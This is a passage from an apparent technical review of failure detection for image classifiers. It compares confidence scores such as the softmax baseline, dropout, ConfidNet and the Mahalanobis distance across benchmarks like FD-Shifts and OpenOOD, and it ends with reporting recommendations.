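DS-AURC summarises all the threshold pairs. Its coverage is the share of familiar images that the system accepts, and its risk is the share of accepted images that are false accepts. Many pairs can give the same coverage, so the metric takes the lowest risk at each coverage level and measures the area under the resulting curve. A system can therefore reach full coverage without accepting any outliers. For a classifier with 77.3 percent accuracy, a perfect ranking would have an area of 0.028, however many outliers the test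 contains. This is an advantage over the AURC used by Kim and colleagues, where outliers alone raised the best possible value to about 0.70.

### Results on OpenOOD

The paper tested many detectors on OpenOOD's near and far outliers, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and a transformer for ImageNet-1K. In each cell below, the first number is the detector's AURC alone, with coverage again counting familiar images only, and the second is its DS-AURC when paired with the softmax baseline. All values are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better:

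| Detector | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 202.6 → 202.4 | 368.1 → 367.6 | 241.4 → 241.4 | 98.2 → 98.1 |
| ReAct | 213.5 → 199.6 | 336.0 → 331.4 | 290.8 → 239.3 | 131.9 → 93.4 |
| ViM | 270.5 → 198.4 | 359.4 → 321.1 | 299.9 → 231.7 | 139.8 → 81.9 |
| KNN | 220.8 → 197.3 | 347.1 → 334.7 | 261.2 → 229.3 | 102.7 → 79.1 |
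| Mahalanobis distance | 339.5 → 201.8 | 464.7 → 355.1 | 252.5 → 226.2 | 99.2 → 77.3 |
| Gram | 536.1 → 201.1 | 548.6 → 313.1 | 488.2 → 240.9 | 424.8 → 97.4 |
| SIRC (entropy and feature size) | 198.5 → 196.5 | 349.5 → 348.5 | 264.1 → 241.1 | 118.8 → 98.1 |
| Plug-in rule (residual) | 199.3 → 198.8 | 357.4 → 356.9 | 245.5 → 241.0 | 102.6 → 98.1 |

The softmax baseline was hard to beat with a single score, and no single detector beat it on near outliers for ImageNet-1K. The best pairs of scores lowered the baseline's area by 3 percent on near outliers and 15 percent on far outliers for CIFAR-100, and by 6 and 21 percent for ImageNet-1K. Gram, which checks correlations among a network's features, was the worst detector on its own for CIFAR-100, but it improved the baseline most on far outliers when the two were combined.

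The gains in DS-F1 were smaller. On CIFAR-100, the baseline scored 67.4 percent with near outliers and 57.0 percent with far ones, while the best pairs reached 67.7 and 59.2. On ImageNet-1K, the best pairs added 0.2 and 0.6 points.

Better training can also lower the area. The same paper introduces a training recipe called SURE+, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3 to 81.7 percent. With the softmax baseline as the only score, SURE+ lowered the area for near outliers by 14 percent, while adding the best second score lowered it by 3 percent. On ImageNet-1K, with a larger transformer, SURE+ lowered this area by 7 percent, while adding ReAct as a second score to a network trained the ordinary way lowered it by 13 percent.

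### How much of the gain comes from choosing thresholds on the test set

Adding a second score cannot make either metric worse. Both metrics use the best pair of thresholds on the test set, and the possible pairs include those where the second threshold is so low that every image passes it, which is the same as using the first score alone. The paper presents this as a guarantee that double scoring never does worse, but the guarantee would also hold if the second score were random numbers.

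Even a random second score could seem to improve the results. Suppose a softmax threshold accepts ten predictions, one of them wrong. A random second score has a 10 percent chance of ranking the wrong one last, and the metric would then use a threshold that removes it. Chance matters little when the system accepts thousands of images, but DS-AURC repeats the threshold search at every coverage level, including those where the system accepts very few.

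Pairing the baseline softmax score with itself adds no information, yet it reduced the area for far outliers on CIFAR-100 from 368.1 to 367.6. Pairing it with Gram gave a much larger improvement of 54, but a search over two different scores has more chances to improve the result by luck. Pairing softmax with a random score would be a fairer control.

One set of published results contradicts the guarantee. The acceptance rule treats both scores alike, so exchanging their roles should not change the DS-AURC. For near outliers on CIFAR-100, however, it was 198.4 with softmax as s_ID and ViM as s_OOD, and 673.0 with the roles exchanged, which is far worse than softmax alone. The paper concludes that ViM is a poor choice for s_ID, but the definition does not allow such a difference. A search that missed part of the range of thresholds could have caused the difference.

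The paper also includes a more realistic test, with thresholds chosen on validation data. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100 throughout, while the outliers changed from CIFAR-10 in validation to MNIST digits in the test. These are the F1 scores in percent:

| Rule | Validation | Test, thresholds from validation | Test, thresholds chosen on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline only | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
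| ReAct only | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair's DS-F1 is 31.9 with thresholds chosen on the test set, but a developer who had to choose them beforehand on validation data would get 26.0. The pair still beat ReAct alone by 1.1 points with the validation thresholds, so its advantage did not come only from searching the test set. But the 5.9 points lost by using those thresholds are more than five times that advantage. The best softmax threshold for the pair was 0.927 on the validation data and 0.371 on the test data.

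The paper also concludes that double scoring reduces the gap between threshold selection and deployment. In this test, however, the gap was larger for the pair than for softmax alone (2.8 points) or ReAct alone (5.4 points). The test covers only one network and one change of outliers, so it does not show how large the loss usually is.

### How the mixture changes the result

The F1 scores in that test are low largely because there were so many outliers. With equal numbers of digits and familiar images, a classifier with 77 percent accuracy could have scored 2 × 0.77 / (2 + 1), or 51 percent, by accepting everything. The best softmax threshold scored only 27.2 percent, so there must have been at least 3.7 times as many digits as familiar images.

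The mixture probably also explains much of the difference in AURC between near and far outliers on CIFAR-100. The softmax baseline separated the two groups from familiar images about equally well, with outlier AUROCs of 80.8 and 79.3 percent, but its AURC was almost twice as high for the far group.

The acceptance rates that Xia and Bouganis measured make it possible to calculate the effect. All their scores accepted 95 percent of right predictions, so only the errors differ. These are the accepted errors among 1,000 images:

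| Outliers among 1,000 images | Softmax baseline | Energy | SIRC (entropy and residual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102 | 135 | 105 |
| 100 | 132 | 155 | 122 |
| 500 | 266 | 243 | 202 |

The baseline is best with 10 outliers and worst with 500. Energy overtakes it when outliers exceed 30 percent of the stream, and SIRC overtakes it at about 3 percent.

Weighting the two kinds of error differently can also reverse the order. With 200 outliers, the baseline accepts 79 wrong predictions on familiar images and 87 outliers, while energy accepts 106 and 71. The baseline makes fewer errors in total, 166 against 177. But if an accepted outlier counts three times as much as a wrong prediction on a familiar image, as in the tests by Narasimhan and colleagues, the weighted total is about 340 for the baseline and 320 for energy.

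Narasimhan and colleagues found a similar reversal when they varied the share of house numbers in the test. They compared the softmax baseline with a network trained on sample outliers to use an extra "reject" class:

| Share of outliers | Softmax baseline | Network with a reject class |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.171 | 0.175 |
| 50% | 0.318 | 0.287 |
| 75% | 0.501 | 0.460 |

The baseline's risk area almost tripled between the first row and the last, although neither the classifier nor the score had changed.

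### Reporting the two failures separately

Papers can instead report separate results for wrong predictions on familiar images and for outliers. A DS-AURC of 0.3 doesn't show which kind of error caused it. With separate results, readers can also weight the two to match their own mix of familiar images and outliers, as in the calculation above, which needed only the classifier's accuracy and three acceptance rates at one threshold.

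Separate results also show trade-offs between training methods. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* compared two ways of altering training images on CIFAR-100. RegMixup, which blends pairs of images, had the better AURC on familiar images (0.052 against 0.060). PixMix, which mixes in textures and patterns, had the better outlier AUROC on far outliers (81.0 against 76.7 percent). A team could reasonably prefer RegMixup if it expects few foreign images, or PixMix if it expects many far outliers.

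Xia and Bouganis note that the failure AUROC of a frozen classifier on a mixture of wrong predictions and outliers is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each is. Energy's AUROC was 82.1 percent for wrong predictions on familiar images and 92.1 percent for outliers. If both errors are equally common, its combined AUROC is 87.1 percent, compared with 90.7 percent for the softmax baseline.

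Separate results do not produce a single ranking, and they can mislead if each uses its own threshold. A team that knows how common unknown classes are in its images and how serious each kind of error is would do better to use a combined risk calculated from those values, and a rough range is often enough. For example, a hospital that expects unknown classes in fewer than a tenth of its images would, on the figures above, choose the softmax baseline over energy. This holds whether it treats accepting an image of an unknown class as equally serious as a wrong prediction on a familiar image or as three times as serious.

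## What comparisons under one protocol found

A paper that introduces a confidence score usually compares it with a few others from its own field, on that field's usual test images. Since 2022, several groups have compared scores from different fields on the same images. FD-Shifts, the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, covers the widest range of failures among these comparisons. Its main result is that none of the published methods it tested beat softmax-based scores across that range.

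### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues trained classifiers on six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs sorted into 13 broad classes), CAMELYON-17 (lymph-node tissue), and a set of animal photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Of their 23 tests, six used familiar images, two used corrupted images, four used images from unseen subclasses, cameras or hospitals, and eleven used images from new classes.

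The comparison used two kinds of classifier on each dataset. One was a convolutional network: a small one for SVHN, VGG-13 for the two CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 for the other three. The other was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and was pretrained on ImageNet before fine-tuning. Results are averages over five training runs, except for the convolutional networks on CAMELYON-17 (ten runs) and BREEDS (two).

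With the convolutional networks, they compared 12 scores:

- the softmax baseline, entropy and the maximum logit (the largest raw output),
- five scores from Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per image, including "dropout softmax", the largest class probability after averaging over the runs,
- ConfidNet,
- the abstention score from Deep Gamblers, and dropout softmax from a network trained the same way,
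- a score by DeVries and Taylor, whose network learns to estimate its own confidence.

With the transformer, they kept the first eight and added the Mahalanobis distance.

These are some of the AURCs for the convolutional networks, multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better):

| Score | Wildlife, familiar cameras | Wildlife, other cameras | Tissue, new hospital | CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | CIFAR-10, corrupted |
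|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 62.3 | 69.5 | 143 | 230 | 93.0 |
| Dropout softmax | 52.6 | 65.9 | 151 | 217 | 81.4 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 144 | 132 | 232 | 88.8 |
| Deep Gamblers, abstention score | 101 | 88.8 | 218 | 376 | 88.8 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 95.8 | 100 | 282 | 241 | 97.5 |

In nine of the 12 tests without new classes (out of 23 in total), none of the last three methods in the table beat the better of the two softmax scores. ConfidNet beat both softmax scores in two of the other three, which used tissue images from the familiar hospitals and from the new one. In the third, on familiar CIFAR-10 images, DeVries and Taylor's score virtually tied with dropout softmax, at 5.22 to 5.23.

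The result looks less one-sided when ConfidNet is compared only with the plain softmax baseline, which needs one run of the network per image instead of 50. ConfidNet had a lower AURC than this baseline in five of the twelve tests, and its AURC was within 2 percent of the baseline's in four more. It did much worse only on the two wildlife tests.

On familiar images, dropout softmax from a network trained with the Deep Gamblers loss had the lowest AURC of all 12 scores on three of the six datasets. The training helped even though the abstention score it was designed to produce did worse there than softmax.

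### Where outlier detectors led

The transformer results show what an outlier detector gains and loses. These are AURCs multiplied by 1,000:

| Test | Softmax baseline | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, unseen subclasses | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| Tissue, new hospital | 62.5 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as near new classes | 238 | 226 | 219 |
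| SVHN, with unseen digits as near new classes | 147 | 146 | 124 |
| SVHN, with CIFAR-100 as far new classes | 53.2 | 52.0 | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-100, with SVHN as far new classes | 456 | 452 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the softmax baseline in all twelve tests without new classes, but better in eight of the eleven tests with them. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that methods from OOD detection are the best choice only for far new classes, except for the Mahalanobis distance on SVHN's unseen digits. Their results show a wider advantage, since with the transformer the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest AURC on three of the four tests with near new classes, including both that paired CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. On the fourth, which used wildlife camera images of unknown animals, it had the worst AURC of the nine scores, 360 compared with 161 for the best.

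Changing the classifier often mattered more than changing the score. On familiar CIFAR-100 images, the softmax baseline had an AURC of 70.2 with VGG-13 and 14.2 with the transformer. Most of this drop came from accuracy, which rose from 75.1 to 91.6 percent, while failure AUROC rose only from 87.4 to 90.3 percent. On the wildlife images, however, the transformer had a higher AURC than ResNet-50 (86.1 against 62.3).

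The benchmark also compared two scores from Monte Carlo dropout, the average entropy of the runs and the disagreement between them. Under shift, disagreement generally did no better than average entropy, contrary to the common belief that disagreement reveals unfamiliar images while average entropy measures ambiguity in the image. With the convolutional networks, disagreement had a worse AURC both on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (88.2, compared with 80.6 for average entropy) and on tissue from the new hospital (164, compared with 151).

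### Probabilities that round to 1

Jaeger and colleagues stored raw outputs in 16-bit precision to save disk space, and the softmax baseline's ranking got worse. This led them to a numerical flaw in the baseline: with limited precision, a probability very close to 1 is rounded to exactly 1. For a two-class network, this happens when the raw outputs differ by more than about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic, 17 in 32-bit and 37 in 64-bit. In 32-bit arithmetic, predictions with differences of 18 and 30 therefore get the same score and can't be ranked against each other.

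The effect was large for the transformer, even in 32-bit precision, which is the usual setting:

| Dataset | Scores affected at 32-bit | Failure AUROC, 16-bit | Failure AUROC, 32-bit | Failure AUROC, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 69.3% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| BREEDS | 52.6% | 72.7% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | 47.2% | 68.8% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 79.3% | 90.1% | 90.3% |

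The nine-point loss on CIFAR-10 implies that at least a fifth of the transformer's wrong predictions had a score of exactly 1. Rounding scores to 1 would not have worsened the ranking if it had affected only correct predictions, because those should rank at the top.

Published softmax baselines for transformers may therefore be too weak, and a new score can appear to beat softmax just by avoiding the rounding. With the transformer on familiar CIFAR-10 images, the Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 1.48, which is better than the softmax baseline in 32-bit precision (3.48) but worse than the same baseline in 64-bit (0.95). Rounding mostly doesn't affect baselines from convolutional networks. With VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, it affected 1.5 percent of the scores, and failure AUROC was 93.7 percent at both precisions.

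To reduce rounding error, Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the raw outputs to 64-bit precision before the softmax, as they did for their own results, or dividing them by a temperature first. Either change adds little computation. Entropy is less vulnerable to this error because computers store numbers near 0 much more precisely than numbers near 1, so the small probabilities of the other classes are not lost to rounding.

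### Medical images

In a similar result that predates FD-Shifts, Bernhardt and colleagues found that no score consistently beat the softmax baseline on images of colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal organs, lungs, breasts and retinas. They trained every network with the same dropout, so that differences between scores would not come from differences in training, and repeated the training five times. Failure AUROCs were above 0.75 on all six datasets, but at a threshold that rejected 20 percent of correct predictions, the scores still missed many errors on most of them.

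TrustScore, which compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class, did well on some datasets but poorly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in the network's features. Bernhardt and colleagues also tried two other network designs, leaving out three scores that required extra training that takes a lot of computation, and again found no score that consistently beat softmax.

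The two studies reach similar results despite preferring different metrics. Bernhardt and colleagues avoided risk-coverage curves because these credit a confidence score for the accuracy of its classifier, and Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC for that same reason. The choice matters for deep ensembles. Bernhardt and colleagues found that combining three networks improved classification on all six datasets, for example from 66.3 to 68.2 percent accuracy on kidney cells, but did not consistently improve failure AUROC. An ensemble could still leave fewer errors undetected than a single network because it makes fewer errors overall. FD-Shifts did not include ensembles, so it does not settle whether they do.

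Five of the six medical tests used only images like the training data. For colon tissue, the test images came from a different clinical centre. Bungert and colleagues then tested nine scores under many more shifts, with chest X-rays, skin lesions, microscope images of cells and CT scans of lung nodules. They corrupted the images, held out clinical sites and laboratory batches, and held out variants of disease. Their results are averages over three training runs. These are some of the AURCs, in percent:

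| Score | Lung nodules, familiar | Lung nodules, unseen variants | Cells, familiar batches | Cells, new batches | Skin lesions, unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 6.69 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 32.4 | 49.3 |
| Dropout softmax | 5.80 | 11.5 | 12.6 | 31.8 | 49.3 |
| ConfidNet | 5.77 | 15.7 | 21.9 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| Deep Gamblers, abstention score | 4.94 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 38.1 | 46.8 |
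| DeVries and Taylor | 4.99 | 20.2 | 12.9 | 51.4 | 45.5 |

Bungert and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, and that dropout softmax was the best overall. They also say that earlier methods did worse than the baseline even in the settings those methods were designed for, but the lung results contradict this. The three other methods all beat both softmax scores on familiar nodules but did worse than both on unseen variants, so a developer who tested only familiar images would have picked one of the three.

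No score detected failures well on the unseen subtypes of skin lesion. The softmax baseline's AURC was 0.54 percent on familiar lesions and 49.3 percent on the unseen subtypes, so on average about half of the accepted predictions were wrong. The choice of score hardly matters at that level. Bungert and colleagues judged the systems too unreliable for clinical use in three of the four tasks.

For skin lesions, dropout softmax and the softmax baseline have the same published AURC in each of the four test conditions. Dropout may not have affected those predictions, in which case the skin lesion results do not help to compare the two scores.

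### Hundreds of ImageNet classifiers

Studies that train their own networks can compare only a few designs. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) took 523 ImageNet classifiers from public collections and applied the softmax baseline to each. The classifiers differed greatly. One vision transformer reached 99 percent accuracy at 47 percent coverage and 95 percent accuracy at 80 percent coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, reached neither accuracy level at any coverage.

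Galil and colleagues isolated the effect of training by comparing pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Distillation, in which a network is trained to match another network's outputs, improved failure AUROC the most, even when that other network had a poor failure AUROC.

Galil and colleagues disagree with Jaeger and colleagues about Monte Carlo dropout. Galil and colleagues found that entropy over 30 dropout runs consistently gave a lower failure AUROC than plain softmax from the same network, although dropout did well at detecting new classes in a companion study. In FD-Shifts, the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, dropout usually helped convolutional networks on familiar images. The choice of entropy explains only part of the disagreement, because dropout entropy also beat the softmax baseline on BREEDS in FD-Shifts, with an AURC of 7.89 against 8.19. A more likely cause is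 that Jaeger and colleagues trained networks for use with dropout, while Galil and colleagues used networks as their developers had released them.

A second conflict concerns temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a constant T before the softmax. Bernhardt and colleagues wrote that it does not affect failure detection, but Galil and colleagues found that it usually improved failure AUROC. With two classes the order cannot change, but with more classes it can. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives these outputs for two images:

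| Image | Raw outputs | Softmax baseline | After dividing by T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plausible classes | 5 and 4, the rest far below | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| One plausible class | 5, and 0 for the other 999 | 0.13 | 0.96 |

In the second image, one class is much more likely than any other, but the other 999 classes each have a little probability. A temperature below 1 removes most of that probability and reverses the order of the two images. In the study by Galil and colleagues, most of the networks whose ranking of images improved had a fitted temperature below 1.

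### Repairing a score after training

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, asked how much of the difference between classifiers comes from the softmax formula itself. They took 84 ImageNet classifiers and left their predictions unchanged. For each one, they tuned alternative scores on 5,000 labelled images and tested them on 45,000 others, repeating this with ten random splits. The best score on average was a normalised version of the maximum logit:

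score = (z_max − μ) / (Σ |z_k − μ|^p)^(1/p),

where z_max is the largest raw output and μ is the average raw output. The developer tunes p, and a large p makes the many small outputs count for little.

The tuned scores helped some classifiers a great deal and others not at all. These are the normalised AURCs for two of them, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is random:

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
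|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Softmax, temperature tuned for log-likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Softmax, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Normalised maximum logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the normalised score reduced the value by 62 percent. The network could then reach 98 percent accuracy at 55 percent coverage, an accuracy it could not reach at any coverage with the softmax baseline. Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably. Normalising makes the ranking slightly worse for a network like VGG16, so a developer needs labelled images to decide whether to use it. On ImageNet, fewer than 500 such images were enough to tune the score.

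After the confidence score was repaired, a classifier's accuracy almost completely determined its AURC, so most of the odd differences between networks came from the score. Galil and colleagues had found that network families kept roughly the same order after temperature scaling. But they tuned the temperature for log-likelihood, and the table shows how much less this helps than tuning it for AURC.

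Cattelan and Silva trace the problem to underconfidence, as in the example with 999 unlikely classes. They suspect it comes from training techniques that soften the labels, such as label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less than full confidence in the true class. This helps to reconcile their results with FD-Shifts, because Jaeger and colleagues trained without label smoothing, so their softmax scores probably needed less correction. Other scores can easily beat softmax on many networks that a developer might download, even if softmax can be hard to beat on networks trained like those in FD-Shifts.

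The normalised score also worked under covariate shift, with settings tuned only on clean images. A ResNet-50 had 80.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet and 58.9 percent on images corrupted at the second of five strengths. To regain 80.8 percent accuracy on the images it accepted, the model could accept 52.3 percent of the corrupted images with the softmax baseline and 58.6 percent with the normalised score.

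### Newer scores and vision-language classifiers

On ordinary image classifiers, studies from 2026 mostly support the older result. *ShiftGuard* measured failure AUROCs of 0.923 for both the softmax baseline and entropy, 0.822 for distance in feature space, and 0.881 for a combination of all three. It tested a single network on familiar CIFAR-10 images and used a simpler distance than Mahalanobis. The results on near outliers for ImageNet-1K in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* also support the older result. A literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) likewise concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones, and that developers can often fix the weaknesses of softmax after training.

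*SpatialUQ* (2026) is only an apparent counterexample, because it defines failures as the quarter of images with the worst Brier scores, not as wrong predictions. On 25,596 chest X-rays, confidence detected these failures with an AUROC of 0.378, worse than chance, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.780. A confident error has a worse Brier score than a hesitant one, so this definition is more likely to count confident errors as failures, which puts any score based on confidence at a disadvantage. The result does not show how well softmax confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones.

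Vision-language models are a more serious challenge. CLIP, the best known, learned from images and their captions. It can classify an image without further training by measuring the image's similarity to a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". A softmax over these similarities gives the class probabilities. The softmax baseline is still the largest probability, but it now depends on which texts the user supplies. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) describes how entropy, energy and the maximum logit can be used in the same way. It also points out that CLIP puts images and texts in completely separate regions of its feature space.

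*ViLU* (2025) tested failure detection for CLIP on 13 labelled image datasets. Maximum concept matching, which applies softmax to CLIP's image-text similarities, beat two methods developed for ordinary classifiers but lost to three methods that learn from data, including BayesVLM and ViLU. ViLU trains a separate model to detect CLIP's errors. ConfidNet takes a similar approach for ordinary classifiers, with less consistent success. The comparison is not entirely even, because maximum concept matching needs no training, but it shows that the softmax score can be improved on for CLIP.

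Another option is to keep the softmax score and change the network. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this by training on artificial examples that push the model away from overconfident answers. Like those of Deep Gamblers, its gains are therefore evidence that better training helps, not that softmax is a poor score.

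Galil and colleagues found that CLIP models were also well calibrated for their size. The best one had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.3 percentage points, smaller than for 96 percent of the models they tested. It had an extra layer trained on labelled images. Adding such a layer made calibration worse for some other CLIP models.

### How far the FD-Shifts result reaches

Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that their convolutional networks were small and not the best available. Their transformer only partly addresses this limitation, because they did not test ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers or DeVries and Taylor's score with it. FD-Shifts therefore does not show whether these methods would beat softmax on a strong classifier.

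The benchmark's methods are also old. The three just named date from 2018 and 2019, and the newest score, the maximum logit for detecting new classes, dates from 2022. The benchmark does not include ReAct, ViM or SIRC, although other studies have since compared them with softmax.

Jaeger and colleagues reimplemented the methods and changed some of their settings, so a weak result could come from the reimplementation rather than the method. To check for this, they compared their results with published ones. Their version of Deep Gamblers had an error rate of 0.54 percent at 80 percent coverage on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.66 percent in the original paper. The Mahalanobis distance was less stable. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, its AUROC averaged 91.1 percent over five runs, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The best run reached 95.2 percent, close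 to the published 95.5.

These checks used CIFAR and SVHN, but ConfidNet's worst results were on wildlife images. Jaeger and colleagues trained it on those images for 5 passes through the data and fine-tuned it for 3, compared with 200 and 20 on CIFAR. The shorter training may have hurt it, although ConfidNet did well on tissue images after only 3 training passes and 1 fine-tuning pass.

The result also depends on judging each method across all the shifts together. No method was best everywhere, and with the convolutional networks, the plain softmax baseline did not have the lowest AURC in any of the 23 tests. It was a safe choice because it rarely did very badly on known classes, whereas several rivals did best on some tests and badly on others. A team that expects one particular kind of failure may do better with a specialised score.

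Averages can hide opposite effects even within one kind of shift. Bungert and colleagues found that dropout improved results on brightened chest X-rays and worsened them on darkened ones. For skin lesions, DeVries and Taylor's score was the best when the new clinic was Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, but others did better when it was the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona.

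## What a report on a failure detector should state

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks to find diseases on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from another. At the new hospital, one network could still rank X-rays with edema (fluid in the lungs) above those without it, with an AUROC of 0.83. But at the threshold chosen at the first hospital, it found only one of the 121 cases, which the AUROC alone would not have shown.

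The table lists what a report needs so that readers can notice such problems. The last column names researchers who recommend each item or used it in their own work.

| What to state | Error it prevents | Recommended or used by |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the detector and the label that fits it | Judging an error detector by how well it finds unfamiliar images | Jaeger and colleagues |
| Classifier accuracy under every method | Rewarding a method for adding errors that are easy to detect | Jaeger and colleagues; Traub and colleagues |
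| One area metric, with its exact definition | Comparing values that different formulas produced | Jaeger and colleagues (AURC); Traub and colleagues (AUGRC) |
| Selective risk at stated coverages, with confidence intervals | Missing a poor result at the threshold a user needs | Traub and colleagues (risk at a coverage); Chapagai and colleagues (intervals) |
| How the threshold was chosen, and on which data | Using test labels that a deployed system would not have | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues; Dang and colleagues |
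| Assumed base rates and costs | Applying a result to a different mix of images | Xia and Bouganis |
| Separate results for each shift | Hiding a failure in an average | Jaeger and colleagues |
| Softmax baseline in 64-bit precision | Beating a baseline that rounding has weakened | Jaeger and colleagues |
| Data used for tuning | Fitting a method to the test outliers | Zhang and colleagues |
| Treatment of tied scores | Letting the order of a file affect the result | Jaeger and colleagues |
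| Number of training runs and their spread | Mistaking a lucky run for a better method | Jaeger and colleagues |

Confidence intervals depend on what counts as one observation. Chapagai and colleagues had 21,834 test X-rays from 6,161 patients at the first hospital, and each X-ray required 12 yes-or-no decisions. Errors on the same patient tend to occur together, so the researchers resampled whole patients 1,000 times. Resampling single decisions would treat decisions on the same patient as independent and usually make the intervals too narrow. Intervals based on patients still leave out the variation between training runs, so a report needs a separate estimate of it.

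A classifier's overall error rate depends on the base rate of each class, as the cervical-cell test by Albzour and Lam shows. Abnormal cells made up 74 percent of their images, whereas most slides in a screening programme are normal. Their ensemble misclassified 11 of 242 normal cells and 14 of 675 abnormal ones, an overall error rate of 2.7 percent. If only 5 percent of cells were abnormal and the error rate within each class stayed the same, the overall rate would be 4.4 percent. For the single network, it would rise from 3.4 to 8.3 percent.

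### Two sets of recommendations from one group

Jaeger and colleagues end their paper with eight recommendations. Researchers should define the intended use, account for a score's effect on the classifier, test a realistic range of shifts, compare methods from all the fields that share the goal of detecting failures, and use a variety of datasets. They should also compute the softmax baseline in 64-bit precision or apply temperature scaling first, treat calibration as a separate task, and use the group's open-source code.

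Jaeger and colleagues' second recommendation is to use AURC as the primary metric. They wrote that it weights accuracy and ranking in a meaningful way. Two years later, Traub and colleagues still called for a joint measure of the two but rejected AURC's weighting. They recommended AUGRC for comparisons across thresholds and kept selective risk for systems with a fixed threshold.

Traub and colleagues also warn against choosing a score for use from a ranking alone. In a few of their comparisons, one score was significantly better than its neighbour in a paired statistical test but had a worse average rank over 500 resampled test sets. This can happen if its rank varies more from sample to sample. They advise looking more closely at the individual scores in such cases.

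A paper can satisfy both sets of recommendations with little extra work. If each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, AUGRC can be calculated from accuracy and failure AUROC. AURC depends on the full order of the predictions, so the paper has to report it separately. Researchers could also publish a file with the confidence of every test prediction and whether it was right. Readers could then calculate either metric and handle ties however they choose.

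### Methods papers and deployment reports

Someone who proposes a new confidence score has to show that it is likely to help with classifiers and images that readers have not tried. This requires several datasets and shifts, strong baselines, repeated training and a metric that covers all thresholds. A deployment report describes one trained system at one threshold in one place. Its readers need to know how many cases the system will refer and how many errors it will accept. The average over five training runs is less useful to them than the result for the network they will install.

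Chapagai and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds again on a local sample before use. Their results suggest that other fitted parts of a detector need local testing too. They combined a network's confidence with a measure of how strongly its explanation focused on the chest, and fitted the combination at the first hospital. Predictions with more focused explanations were slightly more often wrong there, so the combination gave focus a negative weight. In X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, the relationship reversed for one of the networks. Including the focus measure then made the detector worse, raising the AURC for that network's positive findings from 0.415 to 0.427.

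A deployment report also needs a plan for monitoring the system after installation, including who will check a sample of accepted predictions and the error rate at which to stop using it. Coverage is easy to track because it needs no labels, but it can stay the same while accuracy falls.

### Guidance in medicine and aviation

*Metrics reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Menze and colleagues, 2022), a framework developed by a consortium of more than 70 experts, offers guidelines and tools for choosing metrics in biomedical image analysis "in a problem-aware manner". This fits the advice to start from the detector's purpose. The consortium also expects the framework to open up "continuous performance monitoring of AI-based applications", but this is a hope for later work and does not specify which error rate a hospital should monitor or how often.

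Chapagai and colleagues followed the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and cite international guidance for trustworthy AI in health care that lists explainability among its six principles. Developers often provide explanations as saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced a prediction. In the paper's tests, adding the focus of the heatmap to a detector fitted at the first hospital raised failure AUROC by at most 0.011, according to the confidence intervals. Wrong positive findings usually had heatmaps as plausible as those of correct ones. A developer who supplies heatmaps therefore still has to report error rates.

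Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can set the limits of EASA's operational design domain for the whole aircraft, using its position or the weather, or for the image, using properties such as brightness. The two sets of limits do not always match, so a report on an aviation monitor should state which limits the monitor checks and give separate error rates inside and outside them. EASA's definition of the domain does not set a target for either rate.

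### A model report for an invented detector

The following report and all its numbers are invented. A classifier predicts whether a photograph of the retina shows diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. A dropout score determines which photographs go to a specialist.

| Item | Entry for the invented detector |
|---|---|
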